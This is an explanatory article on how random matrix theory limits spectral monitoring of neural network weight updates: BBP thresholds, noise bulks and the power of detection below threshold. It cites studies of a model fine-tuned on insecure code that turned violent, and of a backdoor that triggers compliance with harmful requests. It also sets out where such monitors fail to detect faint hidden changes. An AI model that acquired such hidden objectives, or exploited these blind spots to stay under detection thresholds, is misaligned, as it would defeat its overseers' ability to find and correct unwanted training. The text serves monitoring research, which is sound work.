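# How faint a learned change can be and still show in the spectrum of a neural network's weight updates

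## What does a spectral monitor of training measure?

A neural network's behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights a little at every step so that the network's outputs score better on some objective. A weight update is the change in the weights from one step to the next, or from one saved copy of the network (a checkpoint) to the next. Most of an update is either learning of the intended task or noise, which arises because each step uses only a small random batch of the data. If the network is also learning an unintended behaviour, this adds a contribution, perhaps a faint one, that recurs in the same direction from update to update.

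A spectral monitor is a procedure meant to detect such a contribution from the spectrum of the changes, meaning the singular values or eigenvalues of a matrix built from them. Random matrix theory, which describes the eigenvalues of large matrices with random entries, predicts the spectrum of a matrix that contains only noise. Spectral monitors are attractive for AI safety because tests of behaviour find only what the testers think to ask about. A hidden objective, a goal or disposition that a model acquired in training and that ordinary tests do not reveal, must still be somewhere in the weights.

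### An unwanted behaviour at step 8

Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned language models on computer code with security holes, and a second copy of each model on secure code. They then gave both copies 240 unfinished sentences unrelated to programming, including one that began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". For DeepSeek-V3.1, a model with 671 billion weights, the copy fine-tuned on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the copy fine-tuned on insecure code wrote about going after the person with a gun.

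In one 40-step run of that model, the difference between the twins stayed near zero until step 8 and then grew sharply. By step 8 the model had already learned 93.3% of the coding skill. The case is not typical, since only two of the twelve open-source models in the study went wrong like this consistently. But it is difficult for a monitor because the unwanted change was added to a large, ordinary one that was nearly complete.

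Suppose nobody thinks to ask about betrayal, and the monitor has only the weights after each of the 40 steps.

### Two matrices of changes

Suppose a toy network with three weights receives two updates, (2, 2, 1) and (2, 1, 2), which form the rows of a matrix X. Each update has length 3, since the squares of its entries add up to 9. Their inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries, is 4 + 2 + 2 = 8. The matrix of all the inner products, XXᵀ, therefore has rows (9, 8) and (8, 9). An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, and its eigenvalue is the factor of the stretch. XXᵀ turns (1, 1) into (17, 17) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so its eigenvalues are 17 and 1. The singular values of X are their square roots, about 4.12 and 1. Nearly all the movement lies along one direction in the space of weights, (4, 3, 3), which both updates roughly share.

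If the second update is instead (1, −2, 2), it still has length 3, but its inner product with (2, 2, 1) is zero. Both eigenvalues are then 9 and both singular values are 3. The total squared length of the updates is the same as before (9 + 9 = 17 + 1), but they no longer overlap in direction. We compute a spectrum because it shows this difference and the lengths don't.

A monitor can build its matrix from the changes in two ways. One is to subtract a layer's weights before training from its weights after, which gives the weight difference ΔW, an m by n matrix. The layer multiplies a list of n incoming activations, a, by its weights to produce m outputs, so ΔW·a is how much training has changed the output for that input. The singular value decomposition writes ΔW as a sum of terms sᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, where vᵢ is a direction among the inputs, uᵢ is a direction among the outputs, and the singular value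 sᵢ is the size of the change along uᵢ per unit of input along vᵢ. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) applies this decomposition to published models, using the weights of the original and fine-tuned models but none of the training data. In Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, the fine-tuning method limits each layer's ΔW to rank 32, meaning at most 32 nonzero singular values, whatever the model learns.

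A monitor can instead use a window of the last L updates. It flattens each update into a row of p numbers, one for each observed weight, and stacks the rows into an L by p matrix X. *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories* (Xu, 2026) used L = 10 and p = 163,150,848, with checkpoints 200 training steps apart. *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026) has a smaller example, with L = 20 single-step updates of 131,072 attention weights.

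The p by p matrix XᵀX records how every pair of weights moves together, but for Xu's network it would have about 2.7 × 10¹⁶ entries. The Gram matrix XXᵀ, which holds the inner products of the updates, is only 10 by 10 and has the same nonzero eigenvalues, so we can use it instead. If XXᵀu = λu, multiplying both sides by Xᵀ gives XᵀX(Xᵀu) = λ(Xᵀu), so Xᵀu is an eigenvector of XᵀX with the same λ. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026) gives the corresponding direction in weight space as v = Xᵀu/s, where s = √λ is the singular value. In the toy example, this is how (4, 3, 3) came from (1, 1).

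Statisticians usually subtract the average sample before they compute a covariance. The Gram matrix above is computed without that step, which is right for this purpose because subtracting the average would remove any direction that every update contains in equal amounts.

The two matrices hold overlapping information. Summing the rows of a window and reshaping one layer's share into a rectangle gives that layer's ΔW over the window. A persistent direction therefore accumulates in ΔW, but the timing is lost. The window keeps the timing, though flattening discards the distinction between a layer's inputs and its outputs.

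### Signal plus noise

The theory rests on one modelling assumption: the observed change is a low-rank signal plus noise. For a single new direction in one layer,

ΔW = θuvᵀ + E,

where u and v have length 1, θ is the strength of the signal, and E is an m by n matrix of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance σ². A window takes the same form, with v now a direction in the space of all p weights and u a list of how much of it each update contains. The statistical literature often describes the signal by its variance instead. In the version of Johnstone and Paul (2018), in *PCA in High Dimensions*, each sample contains a random amount of the direction, and the variance along that direction is σ² + h rather than σ². Both versions go by the name of a spike, of strength θ or h.

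How well this split describes training is an empirical question. Xu proposes such a split for weight updates and calls it an observation that suggests a conjecture. Labelling the parts is also difficult, because learning to write insecure code itself produces a strong, consistent direction in the updates. A realistic version therefore has an unwanted signal, a larger wanted one, and noise.

Suppose first that there is no signal at all. Take N samples, each a list of d independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance σ², and average the products of every pair of coordinates to get the d by d sample covariance matrix S. The true covariance matrix has every eigenvalue equal to σ². The eigenvalues of S scatter around that value, by an amount that depends on the aspect ratio c = d/N. For large d and N, the law that Volodymyr Marchenko and Leonid Pastur proved in 1967 puts them in a continuous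 band, the bulk, with density

f(x) = √((b₊ − x)(x − b₋)) / (2πcσ²x) for x between b₋ and b₊,

and with edges

b₋ = σ²(1 − √c)² and b₊ = σ²(1 + √c)².

If there are more dimensions than samples (c > 1), a fraction 1 − 1/c of the eigenvalues are exactly zero. *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes* (2026) includes the case c = 0, where the band shrinks to the point σ².

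With σ² = 1 and a hundred samples per dimension, the sample eigenvalues of pure noise fill a band from 0.81 to 1.21. With four samples per dimension the band runs from 0.25 to 2.25, and with one it runs from 0 to 4. *Sample eigenvalue based detection of high dimensional signals in white noise* (2007) plots the same progression, from a tight cluster around 1 to a wide spread at modest values of c. Small matrices also show a wide spread. In *On the Distribution of the Largest Eigenvalue in Principal Components Analysis*, Johnstone (2001) drew one 10 by 10 matrix of pure noise and got sample eigenvalues from 0.003 to 3.07, a ratio of about a thousand, although every true eigenvalue was 1.

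The spread is accumulated estimation error. Each off-diagonal entry of S should be zero, but with N samples it is typically off by about σ²/√N. Each row has about d such entries, and their squared errors add up to roughly dσ⁴/N = cσ⁴. The average squared distance of the eigenvalues from σ² equals the sum of the squared errors of all the entries, divided by d, so it is also about cσ⁴. More samples shrink each error and more dimensions add errors, so d and N matter only through their ratio, c = d/N. The largest eigenvalue is affected most because it belongs to whichever direction the samples happened to vary along most, and when there are many directions, the samples will vary unusually widely along some of them by chance.

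For one layer's noise matrix E, the law puts the singular values between σ|√n − √m| and σ(√n + √m). If the layer is 4,096 by 4,096, they run from 0 to 128σ. A signal of strength θ = 128σ, spread evenly across the layer, moves each weight by only 128σ/4,096, or 1/32 of the noise in that weight. Nobody would find a change that small by inspecting weights one at a time, but the spectrum pools nearly 17 million of them.

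For a window, swap the roles of rows and columns and treat the Gram matrix as the covariance of p samples in L dimensions. In Xu's case c is then about 6 × 10⁻⁸, and pure noise would give ten eigenvalues within about 0.05% of a common value. (Real updates are nowhere near so even: Xu measured a relative spread of 0.688 among the noise eigenvalues in one window, against a prediction of about 0.001.)

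Adding a low-rank signal to the noise does not change the limiting shape of the bulk, because a few values among thousands have little effect on the histogram. *Detection problems in the spiked matrix models* (2023) gives this result for rectangular matrices. A signal stronger than the BBP threshold (named after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché) does produce an outlier, a singular value or eigenvalue outside the bulk. This is why so much of the theory concerns the bulk's upper edge.

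### Errors of detection

A monitor has to decide from a spectrum whether a signal is present. It can give a false alarm when the matrix contains only noise, or miss a signal that is there. A higher alarm level makes false alarms rarer but misses more common. Johnstone worked out how the largest eigenvalue of pure noise fluctuates around the edge, and his formula gives an alarm level for any chosen false alarm rate. For the 4,096 by 4,096 layer, if the noise is of the assumed kind, a false alarm rate of 1% corresponds to a level of about 128.3σ for the top singular value, only slightly above the edge.

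Nagda and Wein (2026), in *From Weak to Strong Testing in Gaussian Models*, define the two standards of success that the theory uses. Strong detection means that the rates of false alarms and misses both go to zero as the matrix grows. Weak detection requires only that the test beat a coin toss by some fixed margin, however large the matrix. *Fundamental limits of detection in the spiked Wigner model* (2018) shows that when the signal is faint enough, any event whose probability vanishes under pure noise also has vanishing probability when the signal is present. A test whose false alarm rate goes to zero will therefore miss such a signal almost every time, so no test can achieve strong detection.

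Weak detection is a poor basis for an alarm during training because a monitor has to decide repeatedly. Even at a 1% false alarm rate, 40 independent decisions, one for each step of the insecure-code run, would produce at least one false alarm about a third of the time. Decisions from overlapping windows are not independent, which lowers that figure somewhat, but testing the hundreds of matrices in a large model raises it. The alarm also has to come soon enough after a change starts to be useful. The time between the two, at a fixed rate of false alarms, is the detection delay. With a window of ten single-step updates, the first full window in that run would close at step 10, two steps after the last clean checkpoint.

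### Noticing, locating and identifying a change

An alarm shows that something changed. Detecting a change, finding its direction and identifying the behaviour it produces are separate problems, and solving one does not solve the others.

Detecting a change is useful only with the right baseline. Compared with pure noise, the insecure-code run would very likely trigger an alarm because of the coding skill alone, and so would its harmless secure-code counterpart. The useful comparison is with a reference run, a training run known to lack the behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein had one because they built it. A developer who does not know which behaviour to worry about has a harder time identifying a suitable reference.

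The usual measure of how well an estimate recovers the true direction v is the overlap, the squared cosine between v and the top direction in the data. Noise tilts the estimate even when an outlier is well separated from the bulk, and for a spike below the threshold the top direction is asymptotically perpendicular to v, as Johnstone and Paul explain. When several signals are present, one must also choose which direction to examine. Zhong and Raghunathan examined a model with a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a secret trigger is in the input. In this case the behaviour was complying with harmful requests. A direction that cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it ranked twelfth by singular value in one matrix of one layer. Their method keeps the top 20 directions from each of two matrices per layer, or 1,280 in a model of 32 layers, and then checks the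 activations of incoming prompts against all of them. Because the method monitors a finished model in use, it does not show that the backdoor would have stood out in the spectrum as it formed.

Identifying the behaviour requires more than the spectrum, because a direction in weight space has no label. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) noted that weight differences are not generally interpretable, and trained small add-on modules that make a fine-tuned model describe its own changes in words. In *Imprint Reader*, Chen, Lin and Shao (2026) trained a whole 14-billion-weight model to describe updates, and tested it on new ones. Given a hundred attempts per update, it produced at least one correct description for 16% of the updates that carried a behaviour and 2% of those that carried a fact. The conditions were favourable, because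 the researchers had made each update to instil a single behaviour or fact and had checked beforehand that it worked.

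## At what strength does a new direction separate from the noise?

If the noise is uniform, a new direction separates from it when the direction's strength exceeds the BBP threshold, which depends only on the noise level and the dimensions of the matrix.

### The spiked covariance model

Johnstone proposed the spiked covariance model in 2001 because the sample covariance matrix of real data, such as recordings of speech, often has a few eigenvalues far above the rest. The model describes N samples of d numbers each. The samples have variance 1 + h along one direction, a vector v of length 1, and only noise, with variance 1, along every direction perpendicular to v. (Dividing all variances by σ² reduces noise of variance σ² to this case.) The true covariance matrix has one eigenvalue equal to 1 + h and d − 1 eigenvalues equal to 1.

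Now let d and N grow together with the aspect ratio c = d/N fixed. The largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix tends to

(1 + h)(1 + c/h) if h > √c, and (1 + √c)² if h ≤ √c.

The overlap between v and the top eigenvector of the sample covariance matrix tends to

(1 − c/h²) / (1 + c/h) if h > √c, and 0 if h ≤ √c.

The BBP threshold is therefore h = √c. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché discovered the transition for Gaussian data with complex entries (*Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, 2005).

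The outlier's position multiplies out to 1 + h + c + c/h. This exceeds the true variance 1 + h by c + c/h, because the top eigenvector also includes noise that is correlated with the signal by chance in these samples. Subtracting the bulk edge leaves a gap of (h − √c)²/h. The gap grows with the square of the excess over the threshold, h − √c, so the outlier separates from the bulk very slowly at first.

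Suppose there are 1,000 dimensions and 4,000 samples, so that c = 0.25. The threshold is then h = 0.5, and the bulk runs from 0.25 to 2.25.

| Signal strength h | True variance 1 + h | Largest sample eigenvalue (limit) | Overlap (limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 2.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 1.55 | 2.2545 | 0.12 |
| 0.75 | 1.75 | 2.33 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.375 | 0.83 |

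A new direction produces an outlier when its true eigenvalue, 1 + h, exceeds 1 + √c, which is 1.5 here. This threshold is lower than the bulk edge, (1 + √c)², which is 2.25 here. True eigenvalues of 1.55, 1.75 and 2 therefore all lie within the range of the bulk but produce outliers beyond it. It is easy to compare the true eigenvalue with the edge by mistake, which would put the threshold for h at 1.25 instead of 0.5. In general, this mistake overstates the required strength by a factor of 2 + √c.

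A simulation in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models* (Baik and Silverstein, 2004) illustrates the difference between the bulk edge and the threshold for a true eigenvalue. It used 2,000 dimensions and 1,000 samples, so c = 2, with two true eigenvalues of 3 and 4. Both are well below the bulk edge of 5.83 but above the threshold of 2.41, so the formula predicts outliers, at 6 and 6.67. The simulation produced outliers at 5.85 and 6.40 with Gaussian data, and at 6.01 and 6.73 with data built from random signs.

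### Why there is a threshold

Baik and colleagues derived the critical value through a long calculation and wrote that they did "not have an intuitive reason yet" for it. In *The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of finite, low rank perturbations*, Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2009) gave an intuitive reason by writing down the equation that an outlier must satisfy.

Let S₀ be the sample covariance matrix of pure noise, with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ … ≥ λ_d, and let v_k be the component of v along the kth eigenvector. Raising the variance along v from 1 to 1 + h has the same effect on the eigenvalues as multiplying S₀ by I + hvvᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. A number z is an eigenvalue of the product if the matrix zI − S₀(I + hvvᵀ) is singular, meaning that it sends some nonzero vector to zero. If z is not already an eigenvalue of S₀, we can divide out the factor zI − S₀. The condition is then that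 the matrix h(zI − S₀)⁻¹S₀vvᵀ has an eigenvalue equal to 1. This matrix has rank one, so its only nonzero eigenvalue is its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. Setting the trace equal to 1 gives

v₁²λ₁/(z − λ₁) + v₂²λ₂/(z − λ₂) + … + v_d²λ_d/(z − λ_d) = 1/h.

If v has no special relation to the noise, its squared component along each eigenvector, v_k², is close to 1/d. The left side of the equation is then close to the average of λ/(z − λ) over the bulk. That average is highest when z is at the bulk edge, where it equals 1/√c, and it falls towards zero as z increases. The equation therefore has a solution outside the bulk only if 1/h is below 1/√c, or equivalently if h is above √c.

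With c = 0.25, the left side never exceeds 2. For a signal of strength h = 1, it must equal 1, which happens at z = 2.5. For h = 0.4, it would have to equal 2.5, so no z outside the bulk solves the equation.

The argument depends on the average being finite at the edge. Eigenvalues near the edge contribute large terms because z − λ is small, but there are few of them, since the density of the bulk falls to zero like the square root of the distance to the edge. If the bulk ended abruptly instead, the average would grow without limit as z approached the edge, and a signal of any strength would produce an outlier. The threshold therefore comes from the thinning of the bulk at its upper edge, not from noise alone. *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations* (Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, 2011) works out an extreme case in which the noise is a random orthogonal matrix, whose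 singular values all equal 1. Adding a signal of strength θ then moves the top singular value to (θ + √(θ² + 4))/2, which is above 1 for every positive θ.

In any finite matrix, the exact sum goes to infinity as z approaches λ₁, so there is always a solution above λ₁. Below the threshold, that solution is so close to λ₁ that it looks like the top eigenvalue of pure noise.

The same calculation explains the overlap. In the simplest case, a signal added to a symmetric noise matrix, multiplying the true direction's component along each noise eigenvector by 1/(z − λ_k) gives the top eigenvector. When z is far from the bulk, these factors are nearly equal, so the top eigenvector is close to the true direction. As z approaches the edge of the bulk, the factors for the top few noise eigenvectors become much larger than the rest, and the top eigenvector tilts towards those noise eigenvectors. At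 the threshold, their contribution swamps all the others and the overlap is zero.

### Which data the result covers

Baik and colleagues conjectured that the same threshold holds for real data, the case that matters for neural networks. Baik and Silverstein proved the eigenvalue limits for both real and complex data, Gaussian or not, as long as the entries have a finite fourth moment (the average of the fourth power). Debashis Paul independently proved them for real Gaussian data with fewer dimensions than samples. According to Shi (2013), in *Asymptotic Joint Distribution of Extreme Sample Eigenvalues and Eigenvectors*, Paul also proved that the angle between the top eigenvector and the true direction tends to a nonzero constant. Shi extended that result to non-Gaussian data. The 2009 paper by Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi covers a much wider range of noise spectra, provided that the signal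 and the noise point in unrelated directions.

The formulas are fairly accurate for matrices of modest size. In another simulation by Baik and Silverstein, with c = 0.5 and true eigenvalues of 3 and 4, the predicted outliers are 3.75 and 4.67. They observed 3.78 and 4.59 with 1,000 dimensions, and 3.55 and 4.66 with 100.

These simulations contain two signals, and each produces its own outlier. The theory allows any fixed number of signals, and each has to pass the same threshold, even if the noise matrix already has outliers. In this model, then, a strong direction for the coding skill would not by itself hide a weaker, perpendicular one.

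A direction can also separate below the bulk if the data vary less along it than along the noise directions. This requires c < 1 and a true eigenvalue below 1 − √c. For c = 0.5 and a true eigenvalue of 0.1, Baik and Silverstein predicted a sample eigenvalue of 0.044, which is below the bulk's lower edge at 0.086. They observed 0.044 with 1,000 dimensions.

### The threshold for one layer

The 2011 paper by Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi covers the model of a single layer, ΔW = θuvᵀ + E, with a particular scaling of the noise. In ordinary units, their results are that an outlier appears when

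θ > σ(mn)^(1/4),

and that its singular value is then close to

s = √((θ² + mσ²)(θ² + nσ²)) / θ.

Below the threshold the top singular value stays at the noise edge, σ(√m + √n).

This is the same threshold as before in different units. Suppose the m rows are samples and each contains a random amount of the direction v, with variance hσ². The squared strength θ² is the sum of the squared amounts over all rows, about mhσ². The condition θ² > σ²√(mn) then becomes h > √(n/m) = √c.

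In the 4,096 by 4,096 layer, the noise edge is at 128σ and the threshold is θ = 64σ, so a signal can produce an outlier when its own singular value is just over half the largest one in the noise. For a square n by n matrix, the outlier's position simplifies to s = θ + nσ²/θ. At θ = 64σ this is 64σ + 64σ = 128σ, exactly the edge. At θ = 128σ it is 128σ + 32σ = 160σ, so a signal whose own singular value equals the noise edge produces an outlier 32σ above it.

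A signal at the threshold has only about 1/4,096 of the noise's squared norm (the sum of the squares of a matrix's entries). The squared norm is about mnσ², or 16.8 million σ², for the noise and θ² = 4,096σ² for the signal. If the signal affects all the weights equally, it changes each of them by σ/64.

In a layer that is not square, the data recover one of the two directions, u among the outputs and v among the inputs, better than the other. Above the threshold the overlaps are

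(θ⁴ − mnσ⁴) / (θ²(θ² + mσ²)) for u, and (θ⁴ − mnσ⁴) / (θ²(θ² + nσ²)) for v.

In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, the threshold is about 90.5σ, so a signal with θ = 128σ is well above it. The overlap is 0.60 for the input direction but only 0.375 for the output direction, which has four times as many coordinates for noise to disturb. The inputs that such a change responds to are therefore a better place to start interpreting it.

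If an unwanted direction is not perpendicular to a stronger wanted one, part of it merges with the wanted one, and the threshold applies to the singular values of the combined signal. When the wanted part is much stronger, the second singular value is approximately the unwanted direction's strength θ multiplied by the sines of the two angles between the directions, one in input space and one in output space. If both angles are 45°, only half of the unwanted strength counts towards a separate outlier. The other half slightly changes the outlier already expected from the wanted direction.

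### Close to the threshold

The formulas so far are limits for very large matrices. In a finite matrix the largest eigenvalue also fluctuates, and near the threshold these fluctuations are larger than the gap the monitor has to detect.

For pure noise, the largest eigenvalue's fluctuations follow the Tracy–Widom distribution, which Craig Tracy and Harold Widom introduced in the 1990s. Johnstone's formula for the alarm level uses this distribution. The distribution has a longer tail on the right because the rest of the bulk keeps the largest eigenvalue from falling far below the edge, but nothing comparable limits how far above the edge it can rise. For real-valued data, the distribution has a mean of −1.21 and a standard deviation of 1.27, in units that shrink in proportion to N^(−2/3) as the data grow.

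With 1,000 dimensions and 4,000 samples, one unit is about 0.0086. The largest eigenvalue of pure noise averages 2.240, slightly below the theoretical edge of 2.25, with a standard deviation of 0.011. It exceeds 2.267 about 1% of the time, so that is the alarm threshold for a monitor with a 1% false alarm rate.

For this matrix, a signal has to be some way above the threshold before an alarm is reliable. At h = 0.55, which is 10% above the threshold, the predicted outlier is at 2.2545, only half a unit above the edge and below the alarm level. At h = 0.6 the prediction is 2.267, and the monitor would miss the signal roughly half the time. At h = 1 the prediction is 2.5, far beyond anything the noise is likely to produce.

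Well above the threshold the fluctuations have a different form. They are Gaussian, and they shrink more slowly, in proportion to N^(−1/2). For real data the outlier's variance is

(2/N)(1 + h)²(1 − c/h²),

a result of Bai and Yao that *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes* restates. At h = 1 this gives a standard deviation of 0.039, so the outlier at 2.5 is about six standard deviations above the alarm level. Well below the threshold, the largest eigenvalue has the same limiting distribution as under pure noise, and by itself it tells the monitor nothing. (Tests that use the rest of the spectrum can still do somewhat better than chance.)

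Between these two cases is a critical window, in which the largest eigenvalue changes gradually from one behaviour to the other. Baik and colleagues described the window for complex data. Bloemendal and Virág (2011), in *Limits of spiked random matrices I*, proved the corresponding result for real data with a single spike. They first converted the data matrix into one with the same singular values but with nonzero entries only on and next to its diagonal. In that form the spike changes a single entry, in the corner, which makes its effect much easier to follow. The position within the window is

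w = M(1 − h/√c), where M = (N^(−1/2) + d^(−1/2))^(−2/3).

The largest eigenvalue behaves as it does under pure noise when w is large and positive, and it separates from the bulk when w is large and negative. For w near zero, its distribution lies between these two cases and shifts smoothly upwards as h increases.

For 1,000 dimensions and 4,000 samples, M is about 7.6, and a change of 1 in w corresponds to a change of about 0.07 in h. The signal with h = 0.55 has w ≈ −0.8, which is inside the window. The threshold at this size is therefore a zone from h ≈ 0.43 to at least 0.57, where a stronger signal makes a high top eigenvalue more likely but doesn't guarantee one. The zone's width is proportional to N^(−1/3), so it would be ten times narrower with a thousand times as many dimensions and samples.

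### Detectable but not yet interpretable

At h = 0.55, the overlap is 0.12, so the top eigenvector makes an angle of about 70° with the true direction, and 88% of its squared length is noise.

Increasing the dimensions and samples in proportion does not raise the overlap, which depends only on h and c. With a million dimensions, four million samples and h still at 0.55, the outlier stays near 2.2545, but its standard deviation falls to about 0.0005. That places it about ten standard deviations above the bulk edge, so detection would be practically certain. The overlap would still be 0.12, however, and a researcher who examined that eigenvector to find out what the model was learning would mostly be examining noise. To reach an overlap of one half at this aspect ratio, h has to be about 0.84, nearly 70% above the threshold.

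A related problem is how to clean a noisy matrix by keeping its top singular components and discarding the rest. In *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*, Gavish and Donoho (2013) proved that the best cutoff for a square matrix is (4/√3)√n·σ, or about 2.309√n·σ. This is higher than the noise edge of 2√n·σ, which singular values from pure noise rarely exceed.

In the 4,096 by 4,096 layer, a true signal just above the threshold has strength 64σ, while the top component of the data has a singular value of 128σ and is almost perpendicular to that signal. Keeping the component adds 128²σ² of squared error and still leaves 64²σ² from the missing signal, for a total of 20,480σ². Discarding it leaves only the missing signal's 4,096σ². Keeping the component therefore gives five times as much squared error as discarding it, even though the component is there because of a real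 signal.

The best cutoff for this layer is about 148σ. A signal produces a singular value that high when θ is about 111σ, and the overlap on each side is then two thirds. Strengths between 64σ and 111σ still produce an outlier in a large enough matrix, but its singular component contains so much noise that it reconstructs the change poorly. The cutoff minimises squared error, which is a different goal from finding interpretable directions. A direction poorly aligned with the change might still distinguish inputs with a backdoor trigger from those without one, if the trigger produces a strong response along it.

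The strength of the signal is easier to recover than its direction, because the noise inflates the singular value by a predictable amount. For a square matrix, solving s = θ + nσ²/θ for θ gives

θ = (s + √(s² − 4nσ²)) / 2.

An observed singular value of 160σ in this layer therefore implies a signal of 128σ, for which the overlap formula gives 0.75 on each side. A monitor can thus use an outlier's singular value and σ to estimate how reliable its direction is. Gavish and Donoho estimate σ from the median singular value, which is about 0.81√n·σ for a square noise matrix and is hardly affected by a few outliers. Both this estimate and the threshold assume that the noise is independent and equally strong in every weight.

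## Can anything be detected below the threshold?

A signal below the BBP threshold produces no outlier, but it still shifts the rest of the spectrum very slightly. A test that uses every eigenvalue can therefore do somewhat better than chance. The gain is small except very close to the threshold, and no test that uses only eigenvalues achieves strong detection below it.

### The claim of an absolute limit

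Signal processing researchers faced this question first, because radar and sonar operators have to count sources from a limited number of noisy recordings. In *Sample eigenvalue based detection of high dimensional signals in white noise*, Raj Rao Nadakuditi and Alan Edelman noted that standard methods kept finding too few sources, and they attributed this to "a fundamental asymptotic limit". They defined the effective number of identifiable signals as the number whose true eigenvalue exceeds σ²(1 + √c). If the data contain five signals and two are below this threshold, they expected any method based only on sample eigenvalues to find at most three when the matrix is large. They said a method that also uses the eigenvectors might find weaker signals.

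Nadakuditi and Silverstein (2009), in *Fundamental limit of sample generalized eigenvalue based detection of signals in noise*, extended the claim to noise whose strength differs between directions in an unknown way. The statistician then needs a second set of samples that contain only noise, such as a reference run might supply, and uses it to rescale the data until the noise is uniform. Errors in that second set raise the threshold. If c′ is the number of dimensions divided by the number of noise-only samples, their condition for an outlier works out as

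1 + h > (1 + √(c + c′ − cc′)) / (1 − c′).

With 1,000 dimensions and 4,000 samples, the threshold is h = 0.5 if we know the noise exactly. It rises to 0.74 if we estimate the noise from 10,000 noise-only samples, and to 1.22 if we have only 4,000. Anything weaker than the threshold has been called "asymptotically undetectable".

Onatski, Moreira and Hallin (2013), in *Asymptotic Power of Sphericity Tests for High-Dimensional Data*, replied that this language is "overly pessimistic". They agreed that below the threshold, a test based on the largest eigenvalue detects a signal exactly as often as it gives a false alarm. The same is true of a test based on any fixed number of top eigenvalues. But the full set of eigenvalues still has a slightly different distribution when a signal is present.

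The two groups disagree less than their wording suggests. Nadakuditi and his co-authors denied that *reliable* detection is possible below the threshold. Onatski and colleagues proved that the chance of detecting the signal there never approaches one, which confirms this claim, but they also showed that weak detection is possible and quantified it.

### Why certainty is impossible

The proof uses contiguity, a property the statistician Lucien Le Cam introduced in 1960. Under contiguity, any event that becomes vanishingly rare under pure noise also becomes vanishingly rare when the signal is present. This rules out strong detection of faint signals, because a test that almost never raises a false alarm would also almost never detect the signal.

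The two kinds of data can be contiguous and still differ. Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 60% of the time, and it is tossed once. Heads is weak evidence that the coin is biased, but neither result would settle which coin it is. Similarly, when a learned change is below the threshold, the matrix can give weak evidence of the change but can't settle whether it is there, however large the matrix is.

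Perry, Wein and colleagues (2018), in *Optimality and Sub-optimality of PCA I*, prove contiguity through the likelihood ratio L, which is how many times more probable the observed matrix is with a signal than without one. A test's detection rate equals the average of L under pure noise, counting only the matrices that trigger the alarm. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

detection rate ≤ √(average of L²) × √(false alarm rate),

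where the average of L² is also taken under pure noise. If that average stays bounded as the matrix grows, a vanishing false alarm rate forces a vanishing detection rate.

The average of L², the square of the likelihood ratio, can be calculated for a symmetric n by n noise matrix with an added signal θvvᵀ, in units that put the threshold at θ = 1. The direction v is unknown, so L is an average over all possible directions, and L² is an average over pairs of directions, v and v′. Averaging over the noise leaves the mean of exp(nθ²(v·v′)²/2), where v·v′ is the inner product of the pair. Two random directions in n dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with an inner product of about z/√n, where z is a standard normal variable. The n cancels, and the result is the mean of exp(θ²z²/2), which equals 1/√(1 − θ²).

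The average of L² is finite for θ below 1 and infinite at θ = 1. The calculation therefore gives the BBP threshold without using eigenvalues, and it rules out strong detection below that threshold by any test, as long as v is equally likely to point in any direction. For θ² = 0.5, the average of L² is 1.41, so a test with a false alarm rate of 0.01% detects the signal at most 1.2% of the time.

### How much power remains

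The power of a test is the probability that it detects a signal when one is present. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the most powerful test at a given false alarm rate raises an alarm when L exceeds a cutoff. Onatski and colleagues worked out how L behaves when calculated from the eigenvalues of Gaussian data. Their result depends only on x = h²/c, the square of the signal's strength relative to the threshold, so x equals 1 at the threshold.

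For large matrices, ln L has a normal distribution with some variance V. Its mean is −V/2 for pure noise and +V/2 with a signal. If we know the noise level σ,

V = −½ ln(1 − x),

and if we have to work without knowing it,

V = −½ (ln(1 − x) + x).

The signal thus shifts ln L by V, which is √V standard deviations. A test with a 5% false alarm rate puts its cutoff 1.645 standard deviations above the noise mean, so its power is

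Φ(√V − 1.645),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Statisticians call this curve, as x varies, the power envelope. A real test cannot quite follow it, because the ideal cutoff rule assumes that we know h. The practical version takes the largest value of L over a range of possible strengths, and in Onatski and colleagues' simulations its power came close to the envelope.

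El Alaoui and Jordan (2018), in *Detection limits in the high-dimensional spiked rectangular model*, measured performance by the sum of the two error rates instead. A coin toss scores 1 and a perfect test scores 0. The best test by this measure raises an alarm whenever L exceeds 1, and for large matrices its score tends to

erfc(¼√(−ln(1 − x))),

where erfc(y), the complementary error function, is 2Φ(−√2·y). Their formula assumes that we know σ.

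In the 4,096 by 4,096 layer, where the threshold is 64σ, x equals (θ/64σ)⁴. The table gives power at a 5% false alarm rate. A test that used only the largest singular value would have a power of 0.05 in every row.

| x | θ in the layer | Power of John's test | Best power, σ unknown | Best power, σ known | Lowest sum of errors, σ known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0625 | 32σ | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
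| 0.5 | 53.8σ | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| 0.9 | 62.3σ | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 0.99 | 63.8σ | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

(John's test, from 1971, measures how widely the eigenvalues are spread around their average.)

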